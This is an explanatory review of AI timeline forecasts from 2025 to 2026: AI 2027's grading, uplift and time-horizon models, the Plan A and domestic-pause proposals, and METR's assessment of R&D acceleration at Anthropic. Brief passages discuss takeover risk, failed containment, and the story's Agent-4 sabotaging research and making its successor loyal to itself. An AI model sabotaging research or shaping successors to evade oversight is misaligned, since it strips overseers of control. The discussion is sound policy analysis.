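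Plan A fits one forecast date better than others. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the new government acts in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If AI took over research in 2027 and takeoff lasted nine months, that government would take office too late. The plan fails the first half of Mowshowitz's test if it is read as a timetable. It does better as a list of things to build, because monitoring hardware and a chip register would be useful whenever AI arrived.

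### Objections to the plan

The most common objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming. Naam called it "a made up threat". Mowshowitz disagrees, but accepts that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not possible before 2050. A delay from 2030 to 2035 would not make Plan A a mistake, because the countries could start the agreement later and would have longer to prepare for it.

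Two other critics, Yishan and Prakash, whom Mowshowitz cites, argue that China would never sign a deal that fixed American superiority in place. Alexander replies that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Mowshowitz thinks that if the critics are right, there are probably no terms that both sides could accept, although treaties often look impossible until governments sign them. Alexander's argument also gets weaker with time. If China has caught up by the early 2030s, a tie would give it nothing new, and fear of AI would have to be enough reason to sign.

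Mitchell Porter, a commenter on LessWrong, doubted that anyone could hold AI at the human level for years. He expected millions of expert-level AIs to produce superintelligence soon, whatever the rules. One of the authors answered that inspectors would see any research run on legal chips, and that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. Porter replied that people would lose control of a million digital geniuses regardless of supervision. Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has tried to contain AI of that ability. The authors concede that containment would fail against superintelligence.

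A related worry is that regulators could not control improvements in algorithms even if they could count chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company whose new training method makes its model slightly smarter. The American agency has 200 employees and a queue of other complaints, and by the time it raises the matter, other companies have copied the method. The reader thought such a system could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress. Another commenter reported that Dean had accepted a similar point on a podcast, saying that openness would not be enough and that most of the control would have to come from regulation.

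The first reader would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, since these are physical objects that governments can find. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, during which the countries could revive the agreement. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give a secret project far more power in a world without other advanced computers. The AI Futures Project includes a full shutdown among its alternatives, as Plan S, but prefers Plan A partly because it expects a shutdown agreement to break down eventually, with less achieved in the time gained.

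Naam also objects that the plan gives governments dangerous powers over computing. Mowshowitz answers that free countries have accepted harsher restrictions in wars and during the Covid pandemic without becoming dictatorships. The comparison shows that such powers can be temporary, but wars and pandemics end sooner than the inspections in Plan A would. A reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* raised the more immediate danger that, if voters already hate the AI companies by 2028, a candidate could promise to nationalise them. *AI 2040* never considers this. Nationalisation would make inspections simpler, but it would also give the President direct control of the most powerful AI.

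### Starting at home

Plan A puts the international agreement before serious domestic regulation. A few weeks after publishing it, its authors suggested that the opposite order might be better. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they propose four kinds of rules that Washington could impose on American companies. They spent less than a week on these proposals and call them tentative.

The simplest way to slow down is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting version sets minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, on the reasoning that a company has little to gain from passing off other work as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

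Another option is a rule that lets companies use an AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have little effect while AI adds little to research but a strong effect during a fast takeoff, so people who doubt a fast takeoff is possible have less reason to oppose it. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself, as Agent-4 tries to do.

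The paper's preferred system, which would limit risk directly, would take longest to prepare. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap it. In the paper's example, takeoff at full speed lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% risk, which the rules reduce to about 40%. By the paper's calculation, if there were three leading companies, each could run a risk of roughly 1% a month.

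At that rate the combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months, about as long as takeoff would last without rules. If the rules extended takeoff by a year, each company's limit would have to be closer to 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The AI Futures Project admits that even 1% is an enormous risk, since American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

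The domestic rules and Plan A differ mainly in how soon they could start and how much time they could gain:

| | Domestic rules | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | The US government | The United States and China, then other countries |
| Preparation | Almost none for a pause | One to two years, or a costly shutdown at first |
| Time gained | About a year, unless China also slows down | Years, possibly decades |
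| Verification | Auditors inside companies | Hardware that can withstand a hostile state |
| Likeliest way to fail | China catches up | The agreement breaks down |

The domestic rules suit an early arrival because a pause could begin at once. They also give the government experience it could use in a later agreement with China. But on their own they provide too little time if, as Kokotajlo expects, alignment takes more than a year. They are also much less useful if AI arrives in the 2030s and America no longer has a lead to give up.

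The authors are confident that strict limits should apply by the time an automated coder exists. In August 2026, their medians for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether to begin strict limits immediately. Some thought this was clearly worthwhile, while others thought the benefit was small or doubtful because slowing down early adds more time before the automated coder than after it, and they think the time after it is most valuable. Waiting is also risky because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. They all supported trying out moderate limits immediately, including a rule that companies spend 5–20% of their compute on published safety research. By November, when their dates had returned to 2027, they were calling for an industry-wide pause.

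## February to August 2026: faster evidence and earlier dates

The authors began to move their dates closer again in early 2026. New coding models had surprised them, and METR had measured faster growth than before. They could also check *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 against events for the first time, now that the year was over.

### Grading the scenario

AI Futures Project published the results in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each numerical prediction by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. A score of 100% meant that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 50% meant that it was half as fast. They averaged the scores and lengthened the rest of the scenario's timeline to match.

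OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion that October. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June. The growth therefore took about six months in reality, compared with two to three in the story, and Lifland later put the real pace at 44% of the story's.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
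| 80% time horizon | A typical model run that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Compute | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Speed-up of software research by AI | Higher than at the start of the story | 17% of the predicted pace |

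Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category and then across categories, because they were less unsure about the supply of compute than about what AI could do with it. That gave 58–66%, which they summed up as roughly 65%. Their reason is good, and their choice lowered their own score, but the result is a rough guide at best, because the same data can give 58% or 84% depending on the method.

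The time-horizon result also depends on which prediction is used. Horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve in the published chart, which Lifland had already disowned. The choice will matter again at the end of 2026, when a run of the old model that matches the story reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, while a matching run of the newer model reaches about a year.

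At 65% of the story's speed, the takeoff that fills 2027 in *AI 2027* would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, thought the 65% average was misleading. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development, and he pointed out that by the authors' own estimate this speed-up, which he thought mattered most, was at only 17% of the prediction. Benchmarks and data centre construction had pulled the average up, and he considered both poor guides to what AI can do in real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly notes that someone can expect high benchmark scores and still expect advanced AI to arrive late, because they consider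 the scores uninformative.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% measured pace rather than level, and came mostly from revising their view of the past. They had published *AI 2027* before METR's first trial, and had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their estimate of that help at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

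The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured pace, as an invented example shows. Suppose the forecasters had estimated in April 2025 that AI made research 10% faster, and had predicted 30% by December. They later revise the April figure to 2% and put the December figure at 14%. The speedup has then risen 4 percentage points from the original estimate, which is 20% of the predicted 20-point rise. If they start from the corrected estimate instead, it has risen 12 points, or 60% of the predicted rise.

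So Newman's figure doesn't show that AI's contribution grew only a sixth as fast as predicted. But a lower starting point still means that the automation of research is further away, even if the growth rate is right. The correction also depends on the authors' estimates of a quantity that Lifland admitted they could not observe directly.

They had a better answer on revenue, which Newman had put at 80% of the prediction. That figure averaged revenue with valuation. Revenue alone was already ahead of the scenario, and by the time of the exchange its lead had grown and valuations had roughly caught up. Kokotajlo argued that revenue is quite directly related to real-world capability. Newman corrected his article and agreed that revenue deserved attention. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion a year was enormous for such a young technology, but small for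 AI as capable as the benchmarks suggested. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

One of Newman's readers pointed out that the scenario follows ordinary trends until early 2027 and only then describes a sudden leap, so accurate predictions for 2025 are weak evidence for the leap. Newman thought that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect a messier future make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland expected useful evidence to appear sooner, but worried that few people would change their minds unless it was obvious.

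### Why the pace rose to 70–90%

In August the authors graded the scenario again and put actual progress at roughly 70–90% of its pace, depending on the metrics and averages used. Some of the increase came from events, above all the growth in revenue and valuations, but the authors had also changed what they graded. They dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench. They also began grading AI's help with research separately for released and internal models.

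The February and August figures average different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much AI progress accelerated. Dropping old predictions was still reasonable, and OpenAI had said in February that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

AI 2027 was most wrong about how much the public would care about AI. A survey its authors had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier. The story's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but most of its mid-2026 chapter on China had not come true. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, Kokotajlo estimated, it would arrive in early 2028.

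### The April update

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also brought their medians for AGI forward by about a year and a half. During 2025 the authors had drifted towards the later dates of the FutureSearch forecasters, but according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" to earlier dates.

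Only some of the reasons for the update were new developments in AI. METR had released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its task set, which showed a faster trend than the old one. Three newly tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast growth seen since 2024. The authors also reexamined the older data. For these reasons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

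Kokotajlo also changed his mind about the target. He had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. A rough calculation separates the two changes. It starts from a horizon of one hour, a round number chosen for illustration, and counts 2,000 hours to a working year:

| Horizon required | Doubling time | Doublings | Months |
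|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.6 | 50 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11.0 | 44 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower target by another 6. The full model includes ever-shorter doublings and AI's help with research, both of which reduce such differences, and Kokotajlo's actual forecast moved by about a year and a half. Lifland's moved about as far, though the update mentions no change to his target. The shorter doubling time probably accounts for most of the change.

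Opus 4.6 counted twice in Kokotajlo's forecast, through its measured horizon and through his impression of it. This may be reasonable, since a model can be more useful than its horizon suggests. But the new target is a judgement, and another forecaster could look at the same model and leave the target at three years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also pointed to the success of coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies kept saying automated AI research was close.

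### Where AI did best

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's arguments had helped push Kokotajlo's median to a later date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), however, Greenblatt raised his own probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

He had found that AI could complete very large software projects if it could easily check its own work. The AI writes a set of tests, tries something, sees what fails and continues, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In two such projects, he judged that AI had done 3 to 12 months of useful human work. He estimated that public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked tasks that require no new ideas. That was about 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, but he had expected it to be four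 times as long.

Greenblatt believed that horizons on these tasks were already growing superexponentially. His reason resembles thezvi's 2025 argument that an AI which keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. The first real evidence for that argument comes from only a few demonstrations, on the kind of task that suits AI best.

Most AI research is different because it involves costly experiments and constantly requires judgement. When Greenblatt gave AI a research problem where people had already found the easy improvements, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It mostly adjusted details and was bad at deciding which ideas to spend time on. He thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to work as an agent. His evidence therefore supports an earlier date for automated coding more strongly than it supports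 a fast takeoff.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted to depend less on time horizons, since they still could not say how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they and fellow forecaster Brendan Halstead added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives. Each of the three measures can be used to set the level of capability at which coding becomes fully automated. The model makes a forecast from each measure and combines the forecasts using weights the forecaster chooses.

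The revenue method links the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, so they assumed revenue would multiply by five to seven each year. They then had to guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. If they guessed $1 trillion and the company earned $50 billion now (both figures are invented), revenue growing sixfold a year would reach that level in 20 months.

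Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company sets aside for customers. Coding uplift is much closer to what the forecasters want to know, and they gave it the most weight, but it is the hardest of the three to measure.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help programmers at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the part above 1. If the uplift today is u, the target is U and (uplift − 1) doubles every d months, the time remaining is

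T = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, uplift would reach the target in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would take only 15 months.

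The answer depends most on the starting point:

| Uplift today | Months if (uplift − 1) doubles every 5 months | Months if every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |

The target matters less. The full model's median for it is 32, which the forecasters thought a little too high, but using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months to the forecast. This low sensitivity to the target is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where forecasters disagreed about the target by a factor of 80 or more.

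Its main weakness is that small errors in the uplift estimate can change the forecast substantially when the uplift is near 1. A programmer with an uplift of 1.2 works only 15% faster than one with an uplift of 1.04, but the part above 1 is five times as large. If that part doubles every 5 months, the difference moves the forecast by almost a year.

### How much does AI help programmers now?

The low figures come from METR's second experiment. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* reports that the experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI and new recruits needed 4% less, which are speed uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. The uncertainty is large. For the returning developers, the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more, an uplift between 1.6 and 0.9.

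Both estimates are probably too low. Besides the developers who refused to take part, 30–50% of participants withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also notes that many developers now run several AI agents at once. If someone supervises three jobs for an hour, it is hard to say how long each one took.

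*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It uses values chosen to favour a large effect and still finds a speed-up of only about 20%. Missing data alone is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap between METR's result and an uplift of 2. But the adjustment is rough and addresses only one problem, and the developers were not working at AI companies with the newest internal models.

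Anthropic's surveys of its own staff give much higher figures. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The latest survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo corrected for this by using the date when a model on the trend would have been as capable, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

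METR's first trial had shown that developers' own estimates of their speed can be unreliable. Kokotajlo accepted that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate their uplift, but argued that this wouldn't change the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown. The exaggeration may well have grown, since people who use AI for more of their work have a weaker sense of how long the work would take without it. If true uplift rose from 1.2 to 2, (uplift − 1) doubled every three months, before any correction for Mythos Preview. That would still be fast, but Anthropic would be much further from the target than its staff believed.

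Kokotajlo's starting figure of 2 lies between the surveys and the experiment. He also considered a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research labour overall 1.7 times as productive, which would imply a larger effect on coding alone. He chose a doubling time of 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower than the surveys suggested. These are sensible compromises, but no measurement directly supports either number. Reasonable inputs to the formula put the automated coder anywhere from mid-2027 to 2030.

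### The August dates

The three forecasters gave these dates for the automated coder:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is half a year earlier than the date from the simple uplift calculation, which leaves out AI's growing contribution to research. All three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would give.

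The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, because one person chose all the inputs and the methods use the same projections of compute and software progress. The forecasters said they might have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs.

They also fixed an approximation that had made the forecasts too early. The model had used today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, so it counted some of AI's help twice, as thezvi had suspected of the April 2025 version. The model now also includes the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which slows takeoff and makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely.

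### What the forecasts now assume

Until August, the authors had not made clear whether they were predicting when a milestone would actually arrive or when it would arrive if nobody slowed AI development. Their supplementary material implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but in practice they had thought little about them, and some explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that from then on all their forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

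It also suits their other work, because *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a delay, and a forecast that already allowed for that delay would have been a poor guide to what happens without it.

Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by November 2027, but it doesn't include the chance of a slowdown. If there were a 30% chance that governments or companies would slow development enough to prevent this, and that chance didn't depend on how fast AI was advancing, the probability would fall to 35%. It would fall further if rapid progress made governments more likely to act, which seems plausible.

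A long enough slowdown would also delay the median. The overall chance would reach 50% only when Kokotajlo's own forecast reached about 71%, sometime between late 2027 and the spring of 2030. The delay could be far longer for Lifland, whose forecast extends much further into the future.

The condition makes forecasts harder to compare. In 2025, FutureSearch added about a year to its forecast, partly to account for government intervention. Greenblatt's forecasts include ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI, which he says may be a mistake. The authors' earlier medians mix both approaches, so part of any change between April and August could come from the new definition.

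The condition that nobody slows AI down also makes the forecasts harder to check. If 2028 begins without an automated coder, critics and authors will have to agree on whether anyone slowed AI down, and by how much, before they can judge the forecast. The conditional forecast is still the right one for an official deciding whether to impose a slowdown, because it describes what a slowdown would prevent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, kept the condition when they changed their dates again in November.

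## November 2026: evidence from inside Anthropic and the return to 2027

In August, AI 2027 could only guess how much AI was speeding up AI research, because its only evidence was staff surveys and a flawed experiment. In November, METR published an estimate based on one company's internal data, and it was far higher than AI 2027 had expected. Five days later, AI 2027 returned its forecasts to 2027.

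### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff tried to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and the cost of running AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. According to the METR passages that thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided most of what they asked for but withheld a few items as too sensitive.

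For the main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of ordinary progress in one. The result depends partly on three models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the last of them finished training in September or October. Shortly before METR's result, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest models.

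METR bases its overall judgement on more than the index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

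People still run the research, and AI mostly assists them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) adds that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. That timing is consistent with Claude causing the acceleration, but it proves little if other causes mattered so much in those first months.

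METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress within 12 months. It changed its mind about this several times during the study and is not confident of the answer.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it. The redactions include the reasons for the 80% estimate.

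Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. This is a serious reason to withhold a detailed account of how AI speeds up research, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR says it should. METR's own team saw the full evidence and did not entirely agree on what it meant.

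METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR can do such studies only while companies let it in, and that critics therefore question how well it can act as a check on Anthropic. That dependence is a reason to want auditors with a legal right of access, but a weaker reason to think METR exaggerated, because the finding suggested that Anthropic had reached one of its own danger thresholds just before selling shares to the public.

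### How solid is the doubling?

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the strongest reply that Rodriguez had seen. Ord argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. If that jump is counted separately, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research answered that the scores were never METR's main reason, just the part that Anthropic let it publish. This fairly describes METR's reasoning, but it can't persuade anyone who hasn't seen the unpublished evidence.

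Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, although most estimates are near 2. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its earlier models may have been less closely tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison using public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's finding, but ended up convinced.

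METR gives three reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration: causes other than AI, an index built from tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025. It also gives three reasons why its estimate might be too low: some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, more automation could bring further gains, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez illustrates the last point with mathematics, where growth in scores has not sped up much, although AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

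### From a doubling to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration caused by AI alone makes AI progress now 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, for a speed-up of 1.72.

The answer changes a good deal with the starting figure:

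| Estimate of overall progress | Relative to the earlier rate | Speed-up if AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's plausible range | 1.3 | 1.24 |
| Ord's reading, or with other companies' models included | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| METR's overall judgement | 2 | 1.8 |
| High end of METR's plausible range | 3 | 2.6 |

To speed up overall progress 1.7 times, AI has to make researchers far more than 1.7 times as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of overall progress. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better software has to supply all of the extra progress and must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses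 2 to 3 times. Software research needs experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour productivity has to rise by the square of the software gain, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help each month. She estimates that labour has to become about 10 times as productive.

The same calculation in reverse shows why the August model was so inaccurate. Its forecasters relied partly on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. Taking the square root gives software progress about 1.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, AI was then making overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave a less than 4% chance that the overall speed-up would reach 1.7 by November.

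Cotra's calculation depends on how well labour can replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, unlimited labour would only double research effort in the earlier example, and a speed-up of 1.7 would need more than a doubling. So METR's finding is evidence against a tight compute bottleneck. But any good reason to believe in such a bottleneck would be a reason to doubt that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

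Lifland and colleagues also say that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The story assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so a speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to an AI R&D progress multiplier of 2.4. The story's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 in late 2026. On that conversion, the real world has little or no lead over the story. By either measure, this is a large change from February, when they graded AI's help with research at only 17% of the predicted pace.

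### Filtering the model and extending the trends

The authors produced new dates in two ways. For the first, they kept the AI Futures Model and all its inputs but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's result. The remaining runs show what the model expects of a world where AI already speeds up progress 1.7 times. They also extended several recent trends without the full model. Each date below is for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

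| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help with software research grows faster with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

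A small model by Tom Davidson also predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration, which would put the SAR in 2027.

The earliest date, February, is the least convincing because it assumes an ability that nobody has publicly demonstrated. In the median run that survived the filter, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026. But METR found AI working mainly as an assistant, and in April Greenblatt had found it bad at deciding which ideas were worth its time, though it may have improved since then. The dates are later when runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November accelerate more sharply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months, so the second condition removes the ones that accelerate most.

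The answer depends on unusual combinations of inputs because the filter keeps so few runs. It also assumes that the figure of 1.7 is correct. For someone who gave a speed-up that large a 4% chance, the updated chance depends on how much more likely METR's findings would be if the speed-up were real than if it were not. If they would be five times as likely, the chance rises to 17%, and if 50 times, to 68% (both ratios are invented). METR's access favours a high ratio, but its wide range of plausible values favours a lower one.

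The 4% may have been too low to begin with. thezvi points out that Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He changed his own view only slightly in November and thought that people who changed theirs a lot were correcting an earlier mistake.

The trend-based methods do not need the filter, and most of them still give 2027. But they are not independent of each other, because several use Anthropic's data and all cover about a year of unusually fast growth. The uplift figures also come from employees whose estimates METR distrusts.

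More dramatic extrapolations are even weaker. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If that pattern continued forever, all the later steps together would take less than a year. The April 2025 timelines model got its ceiling from the same arithmetic, which assumes its conclusion. Anthropic's data show one change of pace, and nobody has yet observed another.

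### The new forecast and its condition

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all the authors forecast that the SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

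In *AI 2027* the SAR arrives in August 2027, so the forecast is back at the story's date. The authors now think it more likely than not that AI will take over AI research in 2027, which is a stronger claim than they made in April 2025, when their medians were later than 2027. Their probabilities for TED-AI by the end of 2027 fall on both sides of 50%, so some of them still think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2028 or later.

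They wrote the update quickly because they thought it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the main conclusions. They also tried to work out why the August model had failed, but reached no firm answer. That should lower confidence in any date that comes from filtering the same model. Filtering selects the model's most extreme runs but leaves its equations unchanged, and a model that missed the present by this much may need new ones.

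### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses different evidence to argue that the forecasts are much too early. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own staff give it. At 80% reliability, Google's AI manages tasks that take a person about nine minutes. For OpenAI, Naam gets 16 minutes, after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* chart are more than 100 times too long.

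Some of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the right field may need only a tenth as long. Naam acknowledges this and says that AI 2027 had warned about it. A constant gap also wouldn't matter much, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which takes 20 months if horizons double every four months.

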